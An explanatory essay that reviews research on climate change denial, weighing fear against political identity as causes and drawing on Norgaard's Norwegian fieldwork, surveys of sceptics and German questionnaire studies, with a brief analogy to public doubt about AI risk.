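# Fear, ideology and identity as causes of climate change denial, and what they suggest about doubt over AI risk

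## What denial means, and the two explanations of it

Climate change denial is the rejection or avoidance of three findings: that the Earth is warming, that human activity is the main cause, and that the effects are serious. Scientists dispute very little of this. Jacques and Dunlap (2025), in *Foundations of climate change denial*, put agreement among climate scientists at over 99%. In 2023 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews the research, called the human role unequivocal.

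The public is less sure. Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues surveyed 1,068 American adults in April 2026 for *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026). Of these, 68% thought global warming was happening, 16% thought it was not, and the rest did not know. Asked about the cause, 59% chose mostly human activity and 27% chose mostly natural changes. The results depend on how the question is worded. When the Pew Research Center asked people to pick among three statements about the Earth's temperature, only 48% picked the one that named human activity as the main cause, according to NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026). *Gender differences in climate change denial in Sweden* (2024) reports that across 21 countries, an average of 22% believe human-caused climate change is a hoax, ranging from 9% to 31%.

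A larger group believes the warning but does little about it. In the April survey, 66% of Americans were at least somewhat worried about global warming, and 69% rarely or never discussed it with family or friends.

Researchers have two main explanations for why people reject or ignore a warning this well supported. One is that the warning frightens them. The other is that accepting it would set them against their party, their group or the social order they value. The same explanations could also apply to doubt about catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence, although experts disagree about that risk.

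### Three kinds of denial

The usual terms for describing denial come from research on atrocities. In *States of Denial*, the sociologist Stanley Cohen (2001) asked how people live with what they have heard about torture, famine and massacres, and he sorted their responses by what they deny.

In *literal denial*, a person rejects the facts. The Conversation's *There are three types of climate change denier* cites senators from Australia's One Nation party who have at times maintained that the climate was not changing at all. In *interpretive denial*, a person accepts the facts but interprets them as harmless. Skeptical Science, a website that answers climate misinformation, gives the example of a government in Alberta that points to falling emissions per barrel from its oil sands while rising production raises total emissions. In *implicatory denial*, a person accepts the facts and their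 seriousness but ignores what they imply for how to think, feel or act. An example would be someone who carries a reusable coffee cup, occasionally takes the bus and thinks they have done their part.

In 2004 the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf distinguished three kinds of doubt about climate change. Trend doubt concerns whether the planet is warming, attribution doubt whether humans are the cause, and impact doubt whether the results will do serious harm. Poortinga, Spence and colleagues (2011), in *Uncertain Climate*, applied this division to the British public. Their survey of 1,822 people in early 2010 found far less trend and attribution doubt than impact doubt, but the three were closely correlated. Jacques and Dunlap add policy denial, the claim that measures against warming are useless or harmful, which they found alongside the other three in 108 books that reject climate science.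 Policy denial is rather different from the others, since a person can think a carbon tax useless without disputing the temperature record.

Writers disagree about how these doubts fit Cohen's scheme. The Conversation counts "it is just a natural fluctuation" as interpretive denial, because the speaker accepts the warming but explains it away. *Counteracting climate denial* (Mendy, Karlsson and Lindvall, 2024), a review of 65 articles, classes trend, attribution and impact denial as literal denial. The review's rule seems better for attribution, because the human cause is itself an established fact. Impact denial is harder to classify, and the same review describes interpretive denial as accepting that the climate is changing while denying that it is a crisis. A workable test is whether the person disputes the harm or only its meaning. Rejecting a well-supported projection of heat deaths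 is literal denial, while accepting it but calling the deaths a normal part of progress is interpretive denial.

### Where the word fits

Cohen noticed that his own term, "denial", strictly speaking implies that a person knows at some level what they are denying. Someone who never met the evidence, or who weighed it honestly and found it unconvincing, is not in denial in that sense. Cohen also allows that some denials are true.

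Nobody can check what other people privately know, so in practice we have to use scientific consensus to judge whether doubt is denial. When nearly all experts agree and their conclusion is easy to find, disbelief needs an explanation other than the state of the evidence, though that explanation may be innocent. When experts are split, as they are over AI catastrophe, a doubter shares the view of a good share of informed people. Calling that view denial assumes the answer to the disputed question, so "sceptic" is a fairer word for the doubter. *Science Denial*, a review of the psychological research by Jylhä, Stanley and colleagues, defines denial as the dismissal of *well-established* evidence or of scientific method, which excludes reservations about new or thinly studied claims. Mendy and colleagues object on the same ground to calling climate denial "scepticism", because the word credits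 people with a scientific virtue they are not practising.

The fit is uneven even for climate. Scientists agree most firmly that the climate is warming and that humans are causing it, while Poortinga and colleagues acknowledge legitimate uncertainty about the scale and timing of the impacts. No scientific consensus could settle what counts as implicatory denial, because what a person ought to do about a fact is partly a moral question. Cohen concedes that inaction can be perfectly justified. Jylhä and colleagues advise researchers to leave behaviour and support for policies out of their measures of denial, since people may do nothing because they think one household makes no difference, or oppose a tax because they think it unfair.

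They also treat denial as a matter of degree and avoid the label "denialist". Average denial scores in the populations they reviewed are below the midpoint of the scale, so it is accurate to say that conservatives accept climate change slightly less than liberals do. *Correlates of climate change skepticism* (2024) notes that people who are unsure typically outnumber those who actively reject the science, and that using one pejorative word for both groups has made it hard to tell how many people actually reject it.

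### Two causal claims

According to the fear explanation, people reject a warning or stop attending to it to escape the fear, guilt or helplessness they would feel if they took it seriously. It implies that if the fear were removed and nothing else changed, they would believe the warning, or act on what they already believe. The idea comes from psychoanalysis, which treats denial as an unconscious defence against unbearable emotion. The sociologist Norgaard studied how Norwegians who believe in climate change manage to ignore it. In *Implicatory denial* (2017), she argues that guilt, fear and hopelessness produce a kind of inertia, and that better information will not cure it because ignorance is not the problem. Her argument is about inaction among believers, though. The claim that fear also leads people to say the planet is not warming needs its own evidence.

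In the identity explanation, the sequence starts the same way, but the person rejects the warning because accepting it would conflict with their party, group or ideology. Their belief would therefore change if the group changed its position, even if the evidence and the danger stayed the same.

Both accounts rely on *motivated reasoning*, which means weighing evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants to reach. Jylhä and colleagues say this process is mostly implicit. People seek out some information and avoid other information, search their memories for supporting cases, and combine what they know into an argument that looks logical, while feeling that they have simply thought the matter through. People can want a conclusion for comfort or out of loyalty, so evidence of motivated reasoning does not show which of the two explanations is right, which is often missed in the literature.

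The word "fear" is a second source of confusion. Jacques and Dunlap argue that fear of successful challenges to the status quo motivates denial. In their account, people fear regulation and the loss of a way of life, and they could feel that fear without ever worrying about the climate. The fear explanation concerns dread of the catastrophe itself, so Jacques and Dunlap's argument belongs with identity and ideology.

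So defined, the two explanations lead to different expectations.

| | If fear drives disbelief | If identity drives disbelief |
|---|---|---|
| Who disbelieves? | People who find the danger hardest to bear or feel most helpless, whatever their politics | People whose party, group or ideology the warning offends, whatever their temperament |
| What happens when a message raises fear? | Disbelief or avoidance grows, above all if the message offers nothing to do | Little, unless the message also threatens the group |
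| What happens when party leaders change position? | Little, since the danger is as frightening as before | Supporters follow |
| Does knowledge help? | Not by itself; a fuller picture of the danger may deepen avoidance | Only where it does not collide with the group's position; elsewhere people use it to defend that position |

Actual results rarely fit just one of the two explanations. Mendy and colleagues found the literature divided on frightening messages, with some authors advising against them and others reporting that negative emotion increases concern and support for action. Mendy and colleagues also cite three studies in which education reduced misperceptions, though motivated reasoning limited the gain. In their account of *party cues* (signals from a party or its leaders about what supporters should think), corrections from a Republican politician improved accuracy among Americans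 of all political backgrounds, while corrections from a Democrat did not. The identity explanation accounts for Republicans listening to a Republican, but not for Democrats doing so. A politician who speaks against the apparent interest of his own side may simply be more believable.

### Two further possibilities

Fear and identity may also work together. A frightened person may hold more tightly to their group and its values, and so reject the warning if the group does. In that case, a frightening message should push groups further apart, increasing disbelief in groups that already doubt and belief in groups that already believe. Researchers often name both causes together, but naming both doesn't show whether one strengthens the other. *People want to protect themselves a little bit* (2006), an earlier paper from Norgaard's Norwegian research, traces avoidance to fear, helplessness and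 guilt and also to a threatened sense of identity. *The political psychology of climate denial* (2026), a comment in the journal *Nature Climate Change*, lists existential anxiety and social identity side by side.

A person may also disbelieve without any special motive, because of the evidence they have seen or the sources they trust. Few people can check climate science for themselves, and Jylhä and colleagues accept that laypeople may sincerely think the science unsettled. In the April 2026 survey, a quarter of Americans believed that scientists disagree a lot about whether warming is happening. Fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks have encouraged this view, leading what Jacques and Dunlap describe as a campaign of more than three decades to cast doubt on the science. Between 2003 and 2010, 91 of the organisations involved had a combined income of over $7 billion, though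 that income funded all their activities. The organisers of such a campaign may have strong motives even if the people it misleads are reasoning normally from bad information.

If that is what happens, knowledge should help people of every party, as long as it comes from someone they trust. But trust is hard for an observer to distinguish from loyalty. Jylhä and colleagues describe a study that surveyed adolescents twice and found that those who saw their parents as sceptical about the seriousness of climate change became more sceptical themselves. The adolescents may have been siding with their families, or they may equally have assumed, as children generally do, that their parents were well informed.

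### Correlation, mediation and random assignment

Most research on ideology and denial is correlational, and Jylhä and colleagues think the field relies on it too heavily. A *correlation coefficient*, written *r*, measures how closely two things go together. To calculate it, a researcher converts each person's two scores to distances from their averages, in units of the typical spread, then multiplies each pair and averages the products over everyone. The result ranges from −1 to 1. Zero means no straight-line relation, and a negative value means that one score tends to fall as the other rises. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one score that the other can account for. If *r* between conservatism and disbelief were 0.3, for example, conservatism would account for 9% of the variation in disbelief. Conservatives would disbelieve more on average, but many would not disbelieve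 at all.

A correlation, *r*, does not show what causes what. Suppose that people who disbelieve also report little climate anxiety, meaning distress about climate change as measured by a questionnaire. Calm people may see less danger, or conservative politics may lower both anxiety and belief. Disbelief may also keep people calm, which is what denial does according to the fear explanation. Low anxiety among disbelievers is therefore weaker evidence against that explanation than it first appears. A better test measures how strongly people tend to avoid anxiety in general, whatever they feel about the climate.

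Kirsti Jylhä's doctoral thesis of 2016 did this, and it also illustrates *mediation analysis*, which splits a relation between two things into a part that runs through a third and a part that does not. According to *Science Denial*, which she later co-wrote, a disposition to avoid anxiety predicted climate change denial directly, and also indirectly through conservative ideology. In the simplest version the arithmetic is

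total effect = direct effect + (*a* × *b*)

where *a* is the effect of anxiety avoidance on conservatism and *b* is the effect of conservatism on denial among people equally inclined to avoid anxiety. With invented values of 0.4 for *a*, 0.5 for *b* and 0.1 for the direct effect, the indirect part is 0.2 and the total 0.3, so two thirds of the relation would run through ideology. Her result is what one would expect if fear and identity work together. But the calculation takes the order of causes as given. If conservative surroundings teach people to avoid anxiety, or if some aspect of upbringing produces both traits, the same survey answers would yield a respectable-looking indirect effect anyway.

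*Random assignment* deals with much of this. If a coin toss decides who reads a frightening message and who reads a neutral one, the two groups will on average be alike in politics, temperament, schooling and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. A later difference in belief then comes from the message or from chance, and researchers can use statistical tests to judge how plausible chance is. But researchers cannot randomly assign people's political party or upbringing. Frightening messages also usually contain information, so experimenters have to work to separate its effect from the effect of fear. And when an experiment includes a mediation analysis, the link between people's fear and their disbelief is still a correlation, because only the message was randomly assigned, not how frightened each person became.

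## Fieldwork and interviews: knowing about climate change without acting on it

Much of the case that painful feelings lead people to ignore climate change rests on research in one community in western Norway. Norgaard's *We Don't Really Want to Know* describes her fieldwork there from the summer of 2000 to the summer of 2001. She calls the community "Bygdaby" and puts its population at about 14,000. In *My 2011 'Climate Book of the Year'*, an essay on the book that came out of the research, Hulme gives a population of 12,000 and a stay of ten months. He also counts about 2,400 academic citations of the book.

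Norgaard took part in community life, followed the local and national news, and noted what people left out of their conversations. She also interviewed 21 women and 25 men for one to two hours each. They included farmers, students and retired shopkeepers, and came from six of the nine political parties active in the area. She first asked what they saw as the main problems facing the community, the country and the world. Interviewees often did not mention global warming, so she asked about the strange weather, then whether they thought the climate was changing and whether they talked about it with friends.

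She chose Norway because several common explanations for inaction were weak there. An American who does nothing about climate change may not know the facts, may think scientists disagree, or may lack the time or money. Norwegians were rich, well educated and active in politics, and they tied with Japan for the highest newspaper readership in the world.

Around Bygdaby, October was 4°C warmer than the 30-year average and November was 5°C warmer. Snow came about two months late. The ski resort opened on 26 December with a single run of artificial snow between bare slopes, and a woman drowned when she fell through thin ice on the lake. Between November and January, Norway's three largest newspapers ran 34 stories on climate change.

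Residents themselves connected changes in the local climate to global warming. Eirik, a county employee in his early fifties, told Norgaard that the climate was quite different from when he was a child, and he linked the change to measured levels of greenhouse gases and to drought in Africa. One man said he was not concerned and a couple of people raised doubts, but she met nobody who dismissed the problem.

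Yet according to the publisher's summary of Norgaard's *Living in Denial*, they did not write to the newspaper about it, pressure politicians or cut their use of fossil fuels. Climate change never came up at the strategy meetings she attended, even those of environmental groups. General apathy doesn't explain this, because the same people were politically active on behalf of the wider world.

### From private feeling to shared silence

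Norgaard calls what she saw *socially organized denial*, meaning a community's shared habits of conversation and attention that keep a known and disturbing fact out of daily life. Norgaard (2009) explains how it works in *Cognitive and Behavioral Challenges in Responding to Climate Change*, a background paper for the World Bank.

The failure to act begins with feelings that information about climate change stirs up. One is fear for the future. Bjorn, a father in his mid-thirties, thought people might be unable to live on Earth in a hundred years. Another is helplessness, since governments could not agree on what to do and the carbon dioxide already released would go on causing change. "We must take it as it comes," said Liv, a woman in her late sixties. A third is guilt. Eirik knew that flying raised emissions, but he wanted his wife and children to have the holidays their friends had, and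 he expected trouble at home if he refused.

People then manage these feelings by limiting what they read or hear, avoiding thinking far ahead, and concentrating on something they can do. A review for the Society of Environmental Journalists also lists stoicism, conscientious recycling, and the distractions of shopping and bills. Residents also reassured themselves that America polluted far more, that Norway was a small country, and that Norwegians had been poor until recently.

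Although a person could do all of this alone, it becomes collective through local rules, mostly unspoken, about what to discuss and notice. Residents expected one another to be optimistic, tough and in control, so it was awkward to raise climate change, about which people felt confused and uncertain. Their attention also went to the past and to places that felt close. Norgaard found it more normal in Bygdaby to think about events 200 years ago than about life 20 years ahead. Northern Norway felt closer than Denmark, though Denmark was much nearer. Thinking about global warming means thinking about the future and distant places, which these habits discouraged.

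In *Climate Change in the Age of Numbing*, an excerpt from her book, Norgaard bases this part of her argument on the sociologist Eviatar Zerubavel, who holds that people learn from those around them what to ignore, and that what they ignore then seems naturally irrelevant. Residents with these habits rarely have to push away their fear of climate change, because little in ordinary conversation brings it up. Kjersti, a teacher at the agricultural school, described the result: "We live in one way, and we think in another."

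The first two steps are easier to accept than the third. Residents' interest in Bygdaby's past may have had little to do with climate change. One resident said the town emphasized tradition as an anchor in changing times, and people in many small towns care most about local news. Some of the silence would probably have existed even if nobody had been afraid. The habits could still protect people from fear even if fear didn't produce them.

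### Believers in an oil country

The residents of Bygdaby resembled voters who expect catastrophe from AI but give it low priority. They accepted the science, so their denial was mainly implicatory. Norgaard uses this term, and associates literal denial with oil companies that claimed the climate was not changing. In *Living in Denial*, a review of the book, Harding (2015) similarly distinguishes the residents from right-wing politicians who reject the science. Harding argues that the residents had no interest in deceiving others and many motives for deceiving themselves.

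The study therefore supports fear, guilt and helplessness as causes of inaction, but it offers little evidence about why people deny that the planet is warming, because almost nobody in Bygdaby denied it. The nearest case is Lars, a local politician, who believed in the warming but could not tell whether pollution was the cause. He compared the question to politics, where people have to choose whom to trust, which sounds more like uncertainty about sources than fear. He still thought it wise to pollute no more than necessary.

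Norgaard makes clear that more than fear was at stake. Norwegians thought of themselves as humane people who lived close to nature, but their country had tripled its oil and gas production in ten years. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, Norway had promised to keep its greenhouse gas emissions within 1% of the 1990 level, but by 2001 its carbon dioxide emissions were 20% above their 1990 level. The government argued that producing more Norwegian oil was good for the climate because other countries' oil was dirtier. Norgaard counts such arguments as interpretive denial and concludes that ignoring climate change protected the country's economic interests as well as its citizens' peace of mind.

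This complicates the fear explanation. Eirik's guilt was partly discomfort at failing to be the sort of person he believed he was, which is a threat to identity as much as a painful emotion. But that identity was national, and people of every party could share it, unlike the party loyalty researchers usually use to explain American disbelief.

The economic argument also does not establish that oil wealth caused Norwegians' silence about the climate. Norwegians did benefit from oil, and their silence may have helped the industry, but that benefit was not necessarily their motive. A schoolteacher who avoids a depressing subject at dinner may not be thinking about oil revenue.

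### What American sceptics say they feel

Haltinner and Sarathchandra (2018) argued in *Climate change skepticism as a psychological coping strategy* that fear might also produce outright disbelief in some people. They began with the "ostrich effect", the tendency to avoid useful information because it is unpleasant. For example, investors avoid learning about risks to their money when markets are unstable, and some people at high risk of a disease put off being tested for it.

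This kind of avoidance could explain why people who believe in climate change ignore it, but Haltinner and Sarathchandra saw that it could not explain why others deny it exists. To explain denial, they turned to research on conspiracy theories, which appeal more to people who feel anxious and powerless. A conspiracy theory replaces a vast, diffuse threat with a small group of culprits, which may restore some sense of control. They proposed that some sceptics not only ignore the bad news but replace it with a less threatening story. The paper drew on existing research and offered no new data, so its argument was a hypothesis.

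Three years later, the two sociologists and a literature scholar published evidence on what sceptics feel. *Feeling skeptical* (Haltinner, Ladino and Sarathchandra, 2021) drew on 33 interviews in Idaho coffee shops with people who did not believe in climate change, and on an online survey of 1,000 adults in Idaho, Oregon and Washington. The survey excluded anyone who said both that the climate was changing and that humans were causing it. Everyone else counted as a sceptic, including people who were unsure.

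Respondents rated the emotions they felt when thinking about climate change from 1, "not at all", to 7, "an extreme amount". Most reported little fear. Only 15.7% chose one of the top three ratings for worry, and 11.5% did so for dread. The firmest sceptics were the calmest:

| Group of sceptics | Average worry (1–7) | Average dread (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Deny that the climate is changing | 2.05 | 1.95 |
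| Other respondents on that question | 3.10 | 2.68 |
| Certain that humans do not contribute | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| Unsure whether humans contribute | 3.11 | 2.70 |

About a quarter of the sample called climate change a hoax, and they reported 0.77 points less worry than otherwise similar respondents. Men reported about 0.3 points less worry than women, and worry was a further 0.26 points lower with each step towards the conservative end of a seven-point political scale. By that estimate, a very conservative sceptic would score about 1.6 points lower than a very liberal one. But politics, gender, religion and belief in a hoax together accounted for only about 15% of the variation in worry.

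Among the sceptics who did feel afraid, those who expressed worry mostly spoke of animals, plants and pollution, while those who expressed dread thought about human survival. A man from Salem, Oregon, feared that the human race was doomed. A woman from Spokane wanted to do something for the Earth but felt unable to, and someone in Bygdaby might have said the same. Many saw no link between these dangers and human-caused climate change. Savannah, one of the Idaho interviewees, thought the changing climate was natural and expected the planet to rebalance itself, but she worried about people destroying the habitats of animals she loved.

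Haltinner and colleagues take the hoax believers' calm as support for the 2018 hypothesis that blaming a single culprit makes a frightening problem feel more manageable. They also suggest that conservatives direct their fears towards other groups of people or the economy instead, and that men learn not to express worry. David, an evangelical Christian who believed the United Nations had invented climate change, told them he had no emotional reaction to it and called himself levelheaded.

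A simpler reading is that a man who thinks the United Nations made up climate change has no reason to be frightened by it. Under the coping hypothesis, he was afraid before he came to believe climate change was a hoax, and a single survey cannot show that. Some interviewees also had other sources of reassurance. James, a minister, did not think the climate was changing and trusted God to look after the human habitat.

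The survey bears more directly on the claim that fear makes people shut down. Sceptics who worried more were more supportive of environmental policies, and differences in worry accounted for 11% of the variation in that support. Haltinner and colleagues conclude that researchers should not treat fear as an unhealthy barrier to action, since people can worry about particular things they want to protect. The result fits poorly with a simple version of the fear explanation, but it is only a correlation. Worry about climate change also correlated with worry about pollution at 0.64, so some respondents may have been expressing the same general concern for the environment in several answers.

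The survey also cannot show whether frightened people are more likely to become sceptics, because it excluded people who accepted human-caused warming and so had no comparison group. Its sample matched the region's population by gender and education, although sceptics in the United States are more often men. Since women reported more worry, the sample may slightly overstate how common worry is among sceptics. Of the 33 interviewees, 24 were men, and all 33 had answered a flier in a grocery store or an advertisement on Facebook. People who volunteer to discuss their doubts with a university researcher are probably more talkative, and perhaps more sure of themselves, than most.

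Interviews of this kind are better at showing how sceptics differ. In a book that also includes some former sceptics, Haltinner and Sarathchandra report a much wider range of attitudes than one might expect, including some favourable to the environment. This range is a good reason to doubt any single account of what all sceptics feel.

### Inferring motive from what people say

Fieldwork can detect things that a questionnaire would miss. A survey that asked about worry would have counted Vigdis, a student in Bygdaby, as afraid of global warming. It would not have shown that she felt afraid only when she sat down and thought about it, or that people around her seldom gave her occasion to. By attending meetings, Norgaard could observe that people did not discuss global warming there.

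Norgaard acknowledges that she cannot prove that denial kept people in Bygdaby from responding, and that people rarely notice when they stop paying attention. She had evidence that residents felt fear, guilt and helplessness, and that they did not act, but she had to infer the link between the two. Her inference had some support from residents who said they preferred not to think about climate change.

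The same remark can often support more than one inference. A resident who says "I can't do anything about it" may be defending herself against distress, or she may have correctly judged that one household has almost no effect on the climate. Norgaard lists "Norway is a little land" among the strategies of denial, and it can serve as an excuse, but it is also true. Interviews also bring up a subject that people normally avoid, so some of the guilt may have been a response to being asked about global warming by a visiting environmental sociologist.

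Readers have few ways to check such material. The 2006 article attributes the remark about being unable to do anything to Marit, a mother in her late thirties, while the book excerpt attributes almost the same words to Ingrid, a high school student. This is probably a slip made while changing names, and the argument doesn't depend on it, but readers outside the project can't tell which version is right.

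Norgaard tests her account against rival explanations. She argues that ignorance, selfishness, more urgent needs and confidence that all is well each fail to explain the inaction. Against the last, she cites a 2001 Norwegian survey in which only 14% expected the environment to improve and 31% expected it to get worse. She also cites focus groups held for the American Geophysical Union, a scientific society, in which Americans said they cared about global warming but grew frustrated and kept changing the subject. The researchers who ran the groups concluded that people's main doubt was whether anyone could solve the problem. The American findings make it less likely that Bygdaby's inaction was peculiar to Norway, though they suggest a larger role for helplessness than for terror.

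She also observed that residents used the same strategies to deal with news of global poverty and human rights abuses, which posed little danger to them. Guilt and helplessness could explain this, but fear for their own future could not. The emotional explanation of Bygdaby's inaction on climate change may therefore be right even if dread of catastrophe is a minor part of it.

A study of one community cannot show how much each cause matters. That would require comparing cases in which one cause is strong and another weak, but in Bygdaby the causes occurred together. Nearly everyone knew about the warming, lived in a country made rich by oil, and followed the same conventions about what to discuss. Norgaard also chose her 46 interviewees partly for their knowledge, their ability to express themselves and their rapport with her, so the share who mentioned guilt or fear would not be a fair estimate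 for the town or for Norway.

National figures also fit more than one explanation. The share of Norwegians who were very worried about global warming fell from 40% in 1989 to under 10% in 2001. The sociologist Ottar Hellevik explained the fall by saying that people can live with extreme pessimism only for so long before they look for brighter signs. But Norway's oil production grew quickly over the same years, and the figures would look much the same if prosperity had made the subject less welcome. Studying a second community with the same knowledge and worries but no oil income would have helped to separate the two explanations.

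## Surveys: how well politics and anxiety each predict disbelief

A large survey can include frightened and calm people from every party, so researchers can compare how fear and politics each relate to disbelief, which Norgaard could not do in Bygdaby. They have studied politics this way many times, but fear much less often, and they have seldom measured both in the same people.

### What goes with belief in climate change

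*Meta-analyses of the determinants and outcomes of belief in climate change* (Hornsey, Harris and colleagues, 2016) makes the broadest comparison. A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many studies into one estimate. The paper uses 25 opinion polls and 171 academic studies, covering 56 countries, to estimate how closely belief in climate change correlates with 27 other variables.

Data on demographic variables such as age and party came from the polls, because pollsters try to sample whole populations. Twelve of the polls were American, eight were Australian, and the rest came from Britain and two large international surveys. Data on values, knowledge and behaviour came from academic studies published by April 2014.

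For each variable, they collected the correlation *r* from every study that reported one. Correlations bunch together as they approach 1 or −1, so before averaging them the researchers converted each to

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)]

They gave larger samples more weight and converted the average back into a correlation. The correlation for party was 0.301, meaning that people who intended to vote for a more liberal party were more likely to believe in climate change.

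At that strength, party accounts for about 9% of the variation in belief, which can still mean a large gap between two groups of voters. Suppose half of a population votes for a liberal party and half for a conservative one, and half of the whole population believes in climate change. With a correlation of 0.301, about 65% of liberal voters and 35% of conservative voters would believe in it. If 68% of the population believed, as in the April 2026 American survey, the same correlation would give 82% and 54%. Most conservative voters would then be believers, even though party would be just as strongly related to belief.

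The table does the same for some of the other variables. Its last column is based on the assumption that half of people score high on the variable and half of everyone believes.

| Variable | Correlation with belief | Variation accounted for | Believers among high and low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing nature as fragile | 0.493 | 24% | 75% and 25% |
| Trust in scientists | 0.365 | 13% | 68% and 32% |
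| Thinking that scientists agree | 0.349 | 12% | 67% and 33% |
| Voting for a more liberal party | 0.301 | 9% | 65% and 35% |
| Free-market ideology | −0.296 | 9% | 35% and 65% |
| Individualistic values | −0.275 | 8% | 36% and 64% |
| Hierarchical values | −0.258 | 7% | 37% and 63% |
| Describing oneself as liberal | 0.149 | 2% | 57% and 43% |
| Education | 0.117 | 1% | 56% and 44% |
| Experience of extreme weather | 0.052 | 0.3% | 53% and 47% |
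| Being female | 0.029 | 0.1% | 51% and 49% |

Party predicted belief about twice as strongly as any other demographic variable, including age (−0.125), but several attitudes were better predictors than party. The strongest was agreement with a questionnaire about how fragile nature is and how far people should limit their impact on it. The questionnaire does not mention climate change, but its link with belief may show little more than that environmentalists believe environmental warnings. Because people choose parties partly for their values, the variables overlap and the percentages cannot be added together.

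Belief in climate change correlated more strongly with party (0.301) than with political ideology (0.149), and Hornsey and colleagues conclude that belief follows party more than underlying ideology. That would favour an explanation based on group loyalty. However, the party figure comes only from American and Australian polls, while the ideology figure also includes a survey of 32 countries, and politics and belief are less closely linked in many places than in the United States. The correlations with ideology also varied more from poll to poll. Published estimates of that variation suggest that the true correlation was probably between about 0.2 and 0.4 for party, but anywhere from −0.1 to 0.4 for ideology. Some of the gap may therefore reflect where pollsters asked each question.

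The high correlations for trust in scientists and perceived agreement could also have more than one explanation, because trust is hard to separate from party loyalty. Hornsey and colleagues infer that motivated reasoning links politics to belief. Their results are consistent with this inference, but a correlation between party and belief does not show how people reasoned about the evidence.

### The missing measure of fear

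The 27 variables did not include anxiety or any other measure of fear. Hornsey and colleagues left out perceptions of the risk from climate change, and beliefs about whether people can limit it, because both depend on first believing in climate change.

This was a sensible way to avoid circular results, but it excluded fear and helplessness, which are central to the fear explanation. The meta-analysis shows that party predicts belief better than education, sex or experience of extreme weather, but it cannot compare party with fear.

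A later review, *Understanding climate change attitudes in Europe* by Bourke, Jabbour and colleagues (2025), has the same gap. It covers 93 European studies of belief and concern but excludes studies of emotions such as distress and anxiety, which the reviewers treated as a separate subject from attitudes. Most of the included studies surveyed people only once.

Most research on climate anxiety is too recent to have been included in the 2016 meta-analysis. Carbon Brief's *What is climate anxiety?* reports that a 2025 meta-analysis found 94 studies, covering 170,000 people in 27 countries, and that 81 of the studies appeared after 2020. Anxiety was higher among women, younger adults, people on the political left and people who believed in climate change. In a press release on the same research, idw's *Study* (2025), the lead author, Clara Kühner of Leipzig University, adds that anxious people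 did more for the environment and supported climate policies more.

Politics, belief and anxiety therefore overlap, and these correlations cannot show which of them comes first.

Researchers designed the Climate Change Anxiety Scale, one of the most common questionnaires, to measure how far climate anxiety impairs a person, according to *A meta-analysis on the relationship between climate anxiety and wellbeing* (2024). Someone who dreads the future of the planet but sleeps and works normally could get a low score, so a low score doesn't show that a person is unafraid.

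### Anxiety and denial in a German sample

For her doctoral thesis, *Psychological Self-Protection in the Face of Climate Change* (Wullenkord, 2021), the German psychologist Marlis Wullenkord measured both climate anxiety and several kinds of denial in 1,011 German speakers. The sample came from an online panel, with quotas for age and gender.

To measure denial, she used a questionnaire that Wullenkord and Reese had developed from earlier research on how people defend themselves against bad news about the environment. It has separate sections for five responses:

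- thinking climate change will not be severe for the world
- thinking it will not be severe for oneself
- feeling no guilt about it
- rationalizing one's own part in it, for example by calling one's influence negligible
- avoiding the subject

Wullenkord and Reese class the two about severity as interpretive denial and the other three as implicatory denial. Wullenkord added questions on literal denial. The German answers suggest that literal and interpretive denial are hard to separate. Literal denial and denial of global severity correlated at 0.83, so people who scored high on one usually scored high on the other.

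Wullenkord found that more anxious people generally reported less denial, except that they reported more avoidance. Anxiety was unrelated to the belief that climate change would not be severe for oneself. The overall pattern is consistent with literal denial keeping people calm and avoidance doing so less well. A person who avoids the news still believes that something frightening is happening, and may feel the fear again whenever the subject comes up.

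But the wording of the questions probably accounts for some of the link between anxiety and avoidance. An avoidance item in the Turkish version reads, "When I get worried about climate change, I try to think of something else." Someone who never worries about climate change has little reason to agree. The link between anxiety and belief is similar, since people are rarely anxious about something they think is not happening.

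The anxious Germans were also more willing to act and to support climate policies, so anxiety was associated with both avoidance and an intention to help. A person could act on the problem and avoid it at different times, for example by signing a petition and then switching off the news.

### Ideology, unmet needs and gender

Wullenkord made a more useful comparison with a measure that does not mention the climate. The measure draws on *self-determination theory*, which holds that people need to feel that they choose their own course, can do things well and belong with others. According to the theory, people whose needs go unmet have fewer resources for coping with threats and become more defensive. If fear drives denial, these people should deny more, because they would find warnings about climate change harder to bear.

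This avoids some of the circularity of climate anxiety scales. Deciding that climate change is a hoax may make someone less anxious about the climate, but is unlikely to make them feel much closer to their friends or better at their job.

Wullenkord (2022), in *From denial of facts to rationalization and avoidance*, compared needs with ideology and gender in 1,007 people from the same German sample. She combined three measures of right-wing ideology. *Right-wing authoritarianism* is a preference for conservative norms, obedience and strict punishment. *Social dominance orientation* is a preference for some groups ranking above others. The third measure was the belief that humans are superior to nature and entitled to control it. She dropped a planned fourth measure, system justification, because it barely correlated with the other three.

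The thesis gives the correlations for each kind of denial. A minus sign under "needs met" means people with unmet needs denied more, and a minus sign under "being female" means men denied more.

| Kind of denial | Authoritarianism | Social dominance | Needs met | Being female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal denial | 0.38 | 0.32 | −0.06 | −0.09 |
| Global severity | 0.38 | 0.34 | −0.06 | −0.12 |
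| Personal severity | 0.29 | 0.34 | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Rationalization | 0.32 | 0.30 | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| Denial of guilt | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.14 |
| Avoidance | 0.27 | 0.21 | −0.19 | 0.00 |

Authoritarianism on its own accounts for about 14% of the variation in literal denial, and unmet needs for less than half a percent. For avoidance, the figures are closer, at about 7% and 4%.

When Wullenkord put ideology, needs, gender and personal values into one model, ideology predicted every kind of denial, especially literal and interpretive denial. Needs and gender were weaker predictors and predicted only implicatory denial. People with unmet needs avoided the subject and rationalized more, but they denied guilt less, perhaps because contented people feel less guilty about most things. Men were more likely to rationalize and deny guilt, and women were more likely to avoid the subject.

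In Germany, people with right-wing views scored higher on all six measures. This is evidence against a division like the one Norgaard suggested for the United States, in which the right rejects the facts and the left ignores what they imply. Wullenkord also looked for distinct types of denier, such as people who accept the science but avoid it, and found none. People mostly differed in how much they denied overall.

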